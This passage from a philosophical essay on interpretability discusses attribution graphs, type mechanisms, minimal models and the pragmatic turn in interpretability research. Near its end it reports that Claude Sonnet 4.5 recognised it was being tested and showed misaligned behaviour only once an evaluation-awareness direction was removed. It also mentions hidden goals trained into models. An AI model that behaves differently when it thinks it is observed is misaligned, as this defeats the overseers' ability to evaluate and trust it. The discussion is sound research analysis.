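The 3M requirement allows a variable to correspond to a property or a feature of organisation, so parts need not be single neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that a definition of a mechanism should also allow for computations spread over several neurons or layers. The case for treating neurons as privileged units applies inside an MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, but not in the residual stream, where layers can read and write in any direction.

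A combination of neurons can be a real part of the network if a later neuron responds to it. Suppose the later neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 1, and that the "red" and "transparent" neuron contributes 0.7 while the colour neuron contributes 0.5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give 1.2, so a "red" feature would describe a combination that the network uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure how far the original network represents their "red" and word-pair features. Researchers could test this by activating the same neurons separately and together, and checking whether later layers treat the combination differently.

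Their experiments with small MLPs trained to imitate a larger one show why a search for matching neurons can miss such parts. In an imitation with a quarter as many neurons, about 9% of the original neurons had a close match. Another 7% had no match, but combinations of neurons in the imitation reproduced much of their effect on the output.

Attention provides a clearer example of a distributed part. Bushnaq and colleagues found two pieces, one in the query weights and one in the key weights, that together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces had little effect. Treating each head as a separate part would miss what these heads share.

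A part of the network may also span more than one direction. The 28 addition neurons write into a shared subspace, and their output directions form circles there that represent numbers by their remainders, such as the last digit. If later layers use positions on these circles, a graph with a node for each of the 87 features would divide the representation more finely than the network does. A supernode for a whole circle might then correspond to a real part even if some of its features do not.

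## One prompt or many: token and type mechanisms

Even if every feature in an attribution graph corresponds to a part of the network, the graph describes only how those parts worked together on a single prompt. Researchers usually want to know how a network adds, not just how it added 36 and 59. Philosophers call the mechanism at work on one occasion a token mechanism, and the kind that recurs across many occasions a type mechanism. This sense of "token" is unrelated to the tokens in a prompt.

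### Single cases and general claims

Glennan (2011), in *Singular and General Causal Relations*, contrasts the general claim that heating butter melts it with the singular claim that his stove melted some butter one evening. Generalists hold that singular claims are true because they are instances of a general law, whereas singularists, including Glennan, hold that general claims are true because of what happens, or would happen, in single cases. They include what would happen because a general claim can seem true even if it has no actual instances, as with Christopher Hitchcock's claim that eating a kilogram of uranium-235 causes death. Similarly, a claim about how a network adds covers sums that nobody has given it.

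Some mechanisms work only once. Glennan (2009), in *Ephemeral Mechanisms and Historical Explanation*, calls them ephemeral and gives the death of the critic Roland Barthes as an example. A laundry truck struck Barthes as he walked home from lunch. Chance brought the parts of this mechanism together briefly, but the way they interacted was predictable, because heavy vehicles regularly injure the people they hit.

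Similarly, a prompt activates a combination of features that may never occur again, while the network's fixed weights determine how those features interact. A graph can therefore correctly describe a token mechanism even if no other prompt has the same graph.

How repeatable a mechanism seems also depends on how detailed its description is. Glennan notes that historians explain the First World War both by the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and by a stable system of alliances and armies. The assassination helps explain why that particular war began when it did, and the alliances explain why the great powers went to war at all. Likewise, the full mechanism behind "36 + 59 = 95" may be unique to that sum, while the part that finds the last digit recurs in many other sums.

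Philosophers disagree about whether a one-off process should count as a mechanism. Andersen (2011), in *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, requires regularity but allows several kinds of it. *Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions* (2022) uses the word only for an abstraction that relates types of entity and activity, not for the particular causal chains that instantiate it. By that definition, a graph for one prompt describes only a causal chain. The dispute is mostly about the word, since both sides would need the same evidence to show that the chain recurs.

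### What ties a graph to its prompt

Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as only "locally valid". Researchers build each graph from the attention patterns, transcoder errors and active features of a single run of the network, and all of these can change on another prompt.

The advantage is that a researcher can build a graph from one prompt. Hanna and colleagues point out that earlier circuit-finding methods required researchers to construct a dataset first. But a researcher with one graph, unlike one who started from many examples of a behaviour, has to find out separately how far the graph generalises.

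Even for its own prompt, a graph may not show which parts made a difference to the answer. Glennan distinguishes causes that produce an effect from causes that make a difference to it. One soldier in a firing squad may fire a shot that kills the prisoner, but the prisoner would have died without it because the other soldiers fired too. A graph's edges measure something closer to production, so the graph can include both a path and its backup even if removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged.

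### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the best case for moving from a token to a type, because researchers can list every relevant prompt. Ameisen and colleagues began with the single prompt "calc: 36+59=". In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph, the last-digit path and the size paths, which vary in precision, run through the same three stages:

| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
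| Features for the numbers | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | One is near 30, the other near 59 |
| Lookup features | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | Two numbers of roughly these sizes |
| Features for the sum | The sum ends in 5 | The sum is near 92 |

The network then combines the two paths. For example, if the size path allows any sum from 88 to 97 and the last-digit path gives 5, the answer must be 95. When the researchers reversed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the network's answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it had lost the last digit but kept the approximate size. Suppressing the size features for the two numbers being added weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path.

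The lookup features are there because a transcoder feature can't recognise a sum in one step. Its input is a contribution $u(x)$ from the first number plus a contribution $v(y)$ from the second and a constant $b$. If $h(x,y) = u(x)+v(y)+b$, then

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3) = h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the left side would be large. At least one term on the right would also be large enough to activate the feature, although the sums on that side are 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues say the same limit applies to the network's own neurons. However, a gated neuron can avoid this limit because it multiplies two such inputs. If the inputs are $x+y-4$ and $6-x-y$, their product is positive for whole numbers $x$ and $y$ only when $x+y=5$. In a network with gated MLPs, a lookup step could therefore be an artefact of the transcoder.

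### All 10,000 sums

Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums, as described earlier. These plots show which parts of the first graph recur. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a certain total, and a regular grid means it responds to certain last digits.

In 100 of the 10,000 sums, the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, so the same lookup feature can help with 16 + 29 and 86 + 9. The features for a sum near 92 don't help with 16 + 29, which needs other features. The graph's organisation generalises even though the individual graph does not. Features for the numbers feed into lookup features, which feed into features for the sum.

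The smaller 18-layer model has similar families of features, which suggests that at least two networks share this organisation. Its features are less precise, and it gets 98.6% of the sums right while Haiku gets all of them. The evidence covers only one prompt format and numbers below 100, and a word problem or a sum of three-digit numbers might involve a different mechanism.

### Global weights and interference

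Instead of comparing many graphs, researchers can look for connections that do not depend on the prompt. The part of an edge that runs directly through the residual stream has a fixed strength, or global weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t.$$

This is the cross-layer version of the fixed product that Dunefsky and colleagues used to study connections without a prompt. It omits every route through an attention head because these routes depend on where the head attends.

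The main problem with global weights is interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the features most strongly connected to one that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They also checked 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens of text and found that, even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together.

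To correct for this, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. Suppose that a target feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and that the text has only four positions:

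| Source | Global weight | Activation at each position | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| C | −3 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The target's inputs are 0.8, −1, 2 and 2, so its activations are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which average 1. The product of the target's and A's activations averages 4, so A scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. B has a larger weight than A but never activates the target, so the correction rightly removes it. C also scores zero, although the target would have been active at the second position without it.

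TWERA therefore cannot distinguish interference from successful inhibition. Ameisen and colleagues also found that TWERA gave high scores to many extremely small weights, so its ranking depends heavily on which features tend to be active together. That varies with the sample of text, so a connection that matters only for rare inputs can look like interference. This is a serious drawback when searching for rare but dangerous behaviour.

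Restricting the features works better when the task is narrow. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense without TWERA. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Few other tasks have such a complete list of prompts.

### "During" and the need for supernodes

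Even a very simple behaviour in ordinary language may have no single feature behind it. Ameisen and colleagues tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Each feature may stand for a particular kind of context in which "during" is the right word, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role, and the general feature no longer activates in those cases. An example is a feature that activates for every US city except New York and Los Angeles.

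A description of a type has to leave out such differences. Franklin-Hall (2016) observes in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that a model of a regularity must apply to all the systems that produce its instances, and so must be at least somewhat abstract. Supernodes provide this abstraction. If different "during" features are active on two prompts, a researcher can group both sets under the label "say during" and give the two graphs the same structure.

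The drawback is that the result depends on the researcher's judgement. Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts that activate them, by their effects on the output or by their connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later features in the same direction. But they include some features with mixed meanings, such as one in the "Michael Jordan" group that is more active on the word "synergy".

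A group of features can also be general only because of how someone chose its members. Suppose three features are each active on a different four of the twelve prompts. A supernode containing all three is active on every prompt, but this follows from the grouping and is not evidence of a shared mechanism. Better evidence would be that the three have the same effects on later features, or that replacing one with another does not change the answer.

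### Automated grouping

Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no automated method produced all the groups they needed. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead test each feature on four or five related prompts, then use fixed rules to give it a role and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The earlier comparison of the Dallas and Oakland graphs used this method.

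One feature shows why the extra prompts help. On the Dallas prompt it is most active on "is", so it could be a feature for that word. On the other prompts it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", but always just before "capital". The rules therefore label it as a feature that promotes "capital", a role nobody could have inferred from the Dallas graph alone.

For the Dallas prompt, the automated method grouped 458 features of Gemma 2 2B into eight supernodes, while a human had grouped 21 into five. Birardi and Paulo tested both groupings by suppressing the features for another state and amplifying those for Texas. The network switched to "Austin" for 40 of 49 states with the automated Texas groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. Both tests used the automated method's features for the other states, so they compare only the Texas groups.

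They developed the rules on state capitals and then applied them unchanged to other subjects:

| Question | Successful swaps, automated groups | Successful swaps, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book containing a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

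These figures use the best combination of groups and strengths for each pair, and the random features were given a similar search. The rules carry over well to books but much less to paintings. Automating the judgement makes it explicit and repeatable, but someone still has to choose the rules and check them on each new subject.

### Planning as a type

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define a type by what its parts do, so that different features can play the same role on different prompts. They say that a network plans a word if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

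- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the network to produce the word later on.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the network to produce earlier text that prepares for the word.

The first condition is too weak by itself. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and this may cause it to output "Austin" later. But it would output "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

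Hanna and Ameisen used a simple test of planning, with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article is "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". They used the same rule to find planning features on every prompt. A feature counts if it is active on the last word of the prompt and either promotes the planned word or has that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts. When the correct article was "an", removing these features from Qwen-3 models made it less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common and may not require a plan.

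They also considered a simpler explanation, that an "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly. When they amplified the planning features but kept all other features fixed, the benefit disappeared, so it must depend partly on features in between.

Rhyming couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those for another rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% accuracy on ordinary couplets. This is forward planning, but there was little sign of backward planning, because the new words leading up to the rhyme made the new rhyme no easier to produce than the original words did.

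Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have no single circuit for planning. Successful cases share a motif in which features for the planned word activate other features that prepare for it, but a model may use this motif when choosing articles but not when writing couplets. "Planning" is therefore a type only at a coarse level of description, and evidence from one task provides little information about another.

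Types may also fail to carry over between networks. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes autoencoder features for words that rhyme with "night" in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma feature is also active on the line break after the first line of a couplet, where the network can plan its next rhyme, but the Llama feature is not. A researcher who matched the two features by their labels would miss this difference. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where one can read the coming rhyme from the network's internal state from places where swapping that state changes the rhyme. Only a change in the rhyme shows that the network uses the information there.

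### Which inferences are sound

A graph supports conclusions about its own prompt once interventions on that prompt have confirmed the relevant steps. It gives almost no information about how often the same steps occur on other prompts.

Many graphs can support a claim about a type, but the claim needs a standard for how regular the mechanism must be. In *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, Krickel proposes that a mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if it produces that phenomenon more often than it produces anything else, or if the phenomenon results from it more often than from any other mechanism. Suppose that a network completes 100 prompts correctly, 45 by one mechanism, 30 by a second and 25 by a third. The first mechanism meets Krickel's second condition, but anyone who expected it on the next prompt would be wrong about 55% of the time. For prediction,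 researchers also need to report how often each mechanism occurs.

Small samples also limit such claims. If 20 randomly chosen prompts all show the same path, the path could still be missing from up to about 14% of similar prompts at 95% confidence, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. This calculation does not apply to prompts that researchers picked because their graphs were easy to read.

Inferring from a known type of mechanism to an unseen prompt is the least secure step. Glennan gives the example of Alf, who has a heart attack and dies. Doctors know how heart attacks can kill, but Alf might also have had sepsis that would have killed him anyway, so they still have to show that the heart attack made the difference. Likewise, a known type gives researchers a good candidate mechanism for a new prompt, which they can test by checking whether its features are active there and whether suppressing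 them changes the answer.

If they cannot make that check, they have to assume that the new prompt resembles the ones they studied. This is reasonable for another two-digit sum in the same format. It is much less reasonable for the scrambled request for password-stealing software described earlier, because the network might refuse it through a different mechanism than it uses for the same request in plain English.

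## Explanations that do not map onto a mechanism

Researchers describe a type mechanism by looking for parts and connections that recur across cases. But some systems behave alike even though their parts differ greatly, and several philosophers argue that an explanation of this shared behavior has to leave the parts out. If they are right, a model can explain without meeting the 3M requirement, and a replacement model that works differently from its original might be one such model.

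### Minimal models

Physicists can simulate a fluid with particles that hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and change direction when they collide. Water and oil contain no such grid, but the average motion of many of these particles matches the steady flow of real fluids through a pipe. In both, the speed halfway to the wall is 75% of the speed at the centre, and the speed at the wall is zero.

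Batterman and Rice (2014) hold in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a minimal model like this simulation explains because of an argument that the details distinguishing one system from another make no difference to their large-scale behaviour. Most accounts of explanation would instead credit the simulation's success to features it shares with the fluid. Systems that behave alike despite differences in detail form a universality class, which, as *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* notes, can include possible systems as well as real ones.

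The philosopher Marc Lange replies in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”* that this account leaves unexplained why the explanation runs in only one direction. If the simulation explains the water's flow because both belong to one class, the water should equally explain the simulation. Lange also argues that the account may reduce to one based on common features. The fluid example supports this objection. In the simulation, particles affect only their near neighbours, collisions conserve mass and momentum, and the grid is symmetrical enough not to favour any direction of flow. Real fluids share these features, and the features matter. For example, on a square grid, which favours some directions, the simulated flow is wrong.

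Defenders of minimal models can reply to the objection about direction that they want to explain the pattern across the whole class, so no member has to explain another. This seems right, but it limits the simulation to helping explain why fluids in general flow as they do. We learn little from it about the molecules in any one pipe.

### One equation for many kinds of neuron

Ross finds a similar case in neuroscience. In 1948, Hodgkin injected steady currents into crab neurons and sorted the neurons by how they fired. Class I neurons fire slowly when the current is weak, and their firing rate rises smoothly as the current grows. Class II neurons start firing at a higher rate, which changes little as the current grows. Neurons in the rat hippocampus, the motor neurons of crustaceans and most neurons in the mammalian cortex belong to class I, although their membranes differ a lot. There are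 more than 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has over a dozen types of channel.

Ermentrout and Kopell supplied the main part of an explanation in 1986. It has three steps:

1. Some variables in a detailed model of a neuron settle much faster than others. Researchers replace each fast variable with the value it quickly approaches, which leaves two variables.
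2. The reduced models of class I neurons all go from rest to firing in the same way. At rest, the neuron's state sits at a stable point on a closed loop. As the current grows, this point meets an unstable one and both disappear, so the state travels round the loop and the neuron fires once per circuit.
3. Ermentrout and Kopell proved that a continuous change of variables turns every one-variable model with this transition into the same canonical model:

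$$\theta' = (1-\cos\theta) + (1+\cos\theta)\,r.$$

Here $\theta$ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and $r$ represents the input. If $r$ is negative, the neuron rests. If $r$ is positive, setting $u = \tan(\theta/2)$ gives $u' = u^2 + r$, and one cycle takes time $\pi/\sqrt r$. The firing rate is therefore $\sqrt r/\pi$, which rises continuously from zero as $r$ increases, the defining property of class I.

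The canonical model does not meet 3M, because $\theta$ describes the whole neuron and $r$ comes from outside it. Ross concedes that the equation alone might only describe the behaviour, but argues that the explanation is the equation together with the steps that lead to it. Those steps show why neurons with such different channels behave alike. An account of the channels in one rat neuron instead explains why that neuron fires as it does.

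Kaplan and Craver had written that finding a similar pattern in other systems "does nothing to explain the phenomenon we wanted to explain". That is a fair point about a single neuron, but it doesn't address Ross's question. Mechanists have a better reply, which is that all these neurons combine a fast process that amplifies a depolarisation with a slower one that reverses it, and 3M allows a variable to stand for a feature of organisation. However, class II neurons also have both processes, so this shared organisation does not explain why a neuron belongs to class I. The transition from rest to firing explains that, and it is a property of the whole neuron.

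Ross's example is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that every explanatory model must meet 3M. But the canonical model can omit channels and currents because other people have studied them. It is derived from detailed models whose variables stand for these parts, and researchers rely largely on those models to show that a given neuron undergoes this transition.

### What a computation achieves

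Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, argues that some explanations in neuroscience concern what a computation is good for. The main example is normalisation, in which the activity of a larger group of neurons scales down the response of each one (this is unrelated to the frozen normalisation in an attribution graph). A simple version is

$$R_i = \frac{D_i}{\sigma + \sum_j D_j},$$

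where $D_i$ is the input that drives neuron $i$ and $\sigma$ is a constant. Let $\sigma$ be 1 and let two neurons in the visual system receive inputs of 10 and 30. Their responses are $10/41 \approx 0.24$ and $30/41 \approx 0.73$. If a higher contrast doubles both inputs, the responses are $20/81 \approx 0.25$ and $60/81 \approx 0.74$. The neurons still signal which input is stronger, and by how much, without needing a larger range of firing rates.

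Normalisation occurs in many brain areas, and Louie and Glimcher (2019) note that different biophysical and network mechanisms carry it out. Chirimuuta concludes that studying any one of these mechanisms does little to explain why the same computation is so common. Efficient coding explains this better. Neurons can transmit only a limited amount of information, and normalisation helps them use that capacity well.

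An explanation that does not map onto a mechanism can still be false. *Divisive normalization is an efficient code for multivariate Pareto-distributed environments* (Bucher and Brandenburger, 2022) proves that when there is little noise, normalisation is efficient only if the stimuli follow a particular kind of distribution, in which extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. Researchers can check whether natural stimuli follow this kind of distribution without examining any neurons.

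Wajnerman Paz (2017) accepts that these cases require more than one kind of explanation but regards them as compatible with the mechanistic view. Efficient coding explains why a brain area performs a computation, and a mechanism explains how. The appeal to efficiency also assumes that evolution, development or learning favoured efficient codes. Otherwise, the benefit would be a coincidence and would not explain why the area performs the computation.

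In artificial networks, training provides this causal link. The earlier explanation that cross-layer transcoders merge steps because the shortcut has a lower sparsity penalty is of the same kind. It explains a tendency of many transcoders without describing any particular transcoder's features, and researchers can test it by changing the penalty. But it explains the replacement model's structure, not the original network's.

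### Functional, dynamical and topological models

Daniel Weiskopf defends psychological models whose components have a function but no obvious location in the brain. One of his examples is Hummel and Biederman's model of object recognition. In this model, units representing the same part of an object become active together because they are connected by links that carry signals infinitely fast, which no nerve could do. Weiskopf holds that such models can still explain, because they capture how the system's functions depend on one another.

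Piccinini and Craver reply that functional models are mechanism sketches, which become better explanations as neuroscientists find out what performs each function. This reply works for a component spread over many brain cells, since 3M does not require parts to be in one place. It does not work for the infinitely fast links, because no such links exist for further research to find. These links resemble the constant error terms in a local replacement model, which give the right activations although the original network stores no such constants. Both models may explain something, but not through the links or the error terms.

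Chemero and Silberstein make a bolder claim for dynamical models, such as the equation for finger movements. According to Ross, they wrote in 2008 that a model sufficiently explains a phenomenon if it describes it accurately and predicts what would have happened in other circumstances. In 2013 they added that some systems cannot easily be divided into parts with separate operations, so they have to be explained by their overall dynamics.

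Gervais thinks that prediction, support for claims about other circumstances and unification are not enough, but argues that a non-mechanistic model can explain by providing understanding. The example is a model by Voss in which one system anticipates another:

$$\dot x = f(x), \qquad \dot y = f(y) + k\,(x - y_\tau),$$

where $y_\tau$ is the follower's state a time $\tau$ earlier. Suppose that the follower $y$ runs ahead of the leader $x$ by exactly $\tau$. Then $y_\tau$ equals $x$, the correction vanishes, and $y$ obeys the same law as $x$. For suitable values of $k$ and $\tau$, the follower settles into this state. Anyone who grasps this can see how a system might anticipate another without making an explicit forecast. It does not follow that a person who anticipates an irregular movement does so in this way. Unless something in the person carries the delayed signal, the model offers understanding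 of a possible process only, which makes it a how-possibly explanation.

Philippe Huneman argues that the pattern of connections in a system can explain its behaviour regardless of what the connected things are. If one hub links nine other nodes, removing a node at random leaves the rest connected nine times out of ten, while removing the hub separates the other nine. This is true whether the nodes are airports or species in a food web. Craver replies that such topological models explain when the links stand for real causal connections, which are features of a mechanism's organisation and so fall under 3M.

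Attribution graphs show why Craver's condition matters. For the same network, graphs built with cross-layer transcoders have shorter paths than graphs built with per-layer transcoders. To explain a behaviour by the layout of these paths, a researcher first has to find out which layout, if either, the network has.

### Positions between the two sides

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel treat abstraction as part of mechanistic explanation. In one of their examples, gene X activates gene Y, and both must be active to switch on gene Z. If Y takes five minutes to build up, a three-minute signal to X has no effect on Z. The arrangement filters out brief signals, and a biologist can explain this without describing the molecules. The explanation still maps onto the mechanism, because each gene and each dependency in it is real. A supernode graph could be an abstraction of this kind, but a graph with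 a direct connection that bypasses a real intermediate step is not one if people read it literally, because it misplaces a dependency.

James Woodward's interventionist account does not require a model to describe parts. As Ross summarises it, an explanation has to cite factors that make a difference, meaning that changing them would change the phenomenon. The canonical model meets this requirement for the input current, since it gives a firing rate for each value of $r$, but it cannot predict the effect of blocking one type of channel.

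Woodward's test suits replacement models well because it allows for partial success. The transcoder that turned a two-step Boolean calculation into a lookup table correctly predicts the effect of switching an ordinary input but mispredicts the effect of changing an intermediate value. Researchers can list the changes whose effects it predicts correctly, rather than ask whether it explains the network. A model that fully meets 3M also does better on this test, because its list would include changes to every part it describes.

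Eric Hochstein argues that philosophers expect too much of single models. Scientists usually understand a mechanism through several models, each of which distorts or omits something. On his view, the models explain the mechanism together. This is a sensible description of interpretability research. An attribution graph doesn't show why attention heads attend where they do, but a separate study of those heads can. The models have to be compatible, however. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave opposite accounts of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT licence, and considering the two graphs together does not settle whether the network used grammar.

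### Could an unfaithful replacement explain as an idealisation?

Scientists often explain with models that they know to be false in some respects, such as a frictionless plane. The usual justification is that the false parts make no difference to the phenomenon. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* proposes a more permissive justification, that an idealised model may explain its target's behaviour if both belong to the same universality class. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* extends this to models that distort factors that do make a difference. By this standard, a replacement model could explain a network's behaviour even if none of the model's features corresponded to anything in the network.

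Researchers would have to specify the phenomenon and show that it stays the same across a range of networks with different mechanisms, including the original and the replacement. A match between those two alone would not be enough, because a replacement such as a transcoder is trained to match its MLP and would do so on familiar inputs whether or not the differences between them mattered. Ermentrout and Kopell derived the canonical model instead of adjusting it to imitate particular neurons, so its agreement with many kinds of neuron is good evidence that the differences between those neurons do not matter.

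In the Boolean network example, whether the two models belong to the same class depends on the phenomenon being explained. If the phenomenon is the right answer on the 16 ordinary inputs, it does not matter that one model computes the answer in two steps and the other uses a lookup table. But then the models give the same answers because they implement the same truth table, and the features of the lookup table add nothing to that explanation. If the phenomenon also includes the effect of changing an intermediate value, the two models no longer belong to the same class.

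Stronger evidence of universality comes from networks that nobody trained to copy one another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) describes image generators with very different architectures that produce nearly identical images from the same random noise. This suggests that architecture has little effect on which image appears, but it does not show that the generators compute the image in the same steps.

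Even a successful argument of this kind would leave out how a particular network produces its answer, which many users of attribution graphs want to know. Suppose researchers proved that every network trained on certain text associates Dallas with Austin, whatever its mechanism. The proof would explain why such networks tend to answer "Austin", but it would not show whether a particular network represents Texas as an intermediate step. Someone looking for a deceptive circuit needs to know how one network differs internally from others with the same behaviour, and a universality argument works by ignoring those differences.

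### Regularities shared by many networks

Theories of learning offer explanations that apply to many networks without describing any circuits. Simon and colleagues group these theories under the name "learning mechanics". One of the best examples concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the training loss curves in its most curved direction. When every training step uses the whole dataset and a step size of $\eta$, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value.

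The reason for the number is simple. If the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $\lambda$ the sharpness, each step of gradient descent gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the critical sharpness is 20. A sharpness of 15 multiplies the distance by −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer. A sharpness of 25 multiplies the distance by −1.5, so the swings grow. In a real network the loss is not exactly quadratic, and the growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. Researchers have confirmed detailed predictions of this account, but they still lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

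This explanation passes Woodward's test because changing the step size changes the level at which the sharpness settles. It also applies to networks with different architectures. Scaling laws are just as general but less well understood. A network's loss on new data falls predictably as its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training increase, but Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet use the properties of the data and the architecture to reliably predict how fast it falls. For now these laws are phenomenological models, which shows that a pattern can hold across many networks without explaining them.

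Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. For replacement models, the most useful contribution would be a theory of when networks use sparse features that correspond to directions. Researchers build transcoders on the assumption that networks use such features, partly because people find them easy to read. If a theory of training independently predicted such features, researchers would have a reason besides convenience to describe an MLP in these terms.

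### Mechanism or usefulness as the test

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a view close to Kaplan and Craver's. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

- **Model-level:** they concern the trained network, not the larger system of prompts and tools around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to things that really exist in the network.
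- **Causal-mechanistic:** they follow the process from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show them to be wrong.

This definition excludes explanations by purpose, such as efficient coding, and explanations by general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not regard other kinds of interpretability as useless. They also accept that how precise an explanation should be depends on its use, since a rough intervention requires less detail than a safety guarantee.

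Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to share the network's causal structure. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations match the network's at every layer on a given set of data. This is stricter than matching outputs, but still too weak to ensure a shared causal structure. The lookup-table transcoder lacks the Boolean network's causal structure, yet it would count as fully faithful because it reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs. Requiring the activations to match after interventions as well would exclude it.

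At the end of 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes judging all interpretability research, including reverse-engineering, by its results on "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It rejects approximation error as a measure of progress. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by that measure but felt it had learned little about whether they were useful. Tests on tasks were more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not.

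The post and a talk by the team's leader, Nanda (2025), *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, use the same example. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding of the network was enough.

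The pragmatic view keeps more of explanation than it may seem to. The team's proxy tasks include correctly predicting the effect of an intervention and trying to discover a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Both are close to Woodward's test. The team disagrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly about whether a mechanism is worth describing when the description has no further use.

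Some critics think the team undervalues basic research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding useful results within ten years discourages such work. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to using interpretability tools while judging success by a chosen downstream measure. The historical argument is hard to assess because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded and forget those who failed.

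In the Sonnet example, Google DeepMind reports that several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not increase its misbehaviour. These directions may have removed only the remarks and left the awareness in place, or the direction that did increase misbehaviour may also have pushed the model towards behaviour it would not otherwise have shown. The 8% is a good estimate of what the model would do outside a test only if the first explanation is correct. Google DeepMind acknowledges that side effects are hard to rule out in general. A higher score on the proxy task cannot show which explanation is correct, because both predict the same score.

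Researchers can decide between these explanations without a complete circuit. They could check whether the model's internal signs of recognising a test disappear along with the remarks, and whether the same direction causes misbehaviour in situations that are obviously not tests. Both checks concern what the direction does inside the network, so even a purely practical use of steering can depend on getting a small part of the mechanism right.
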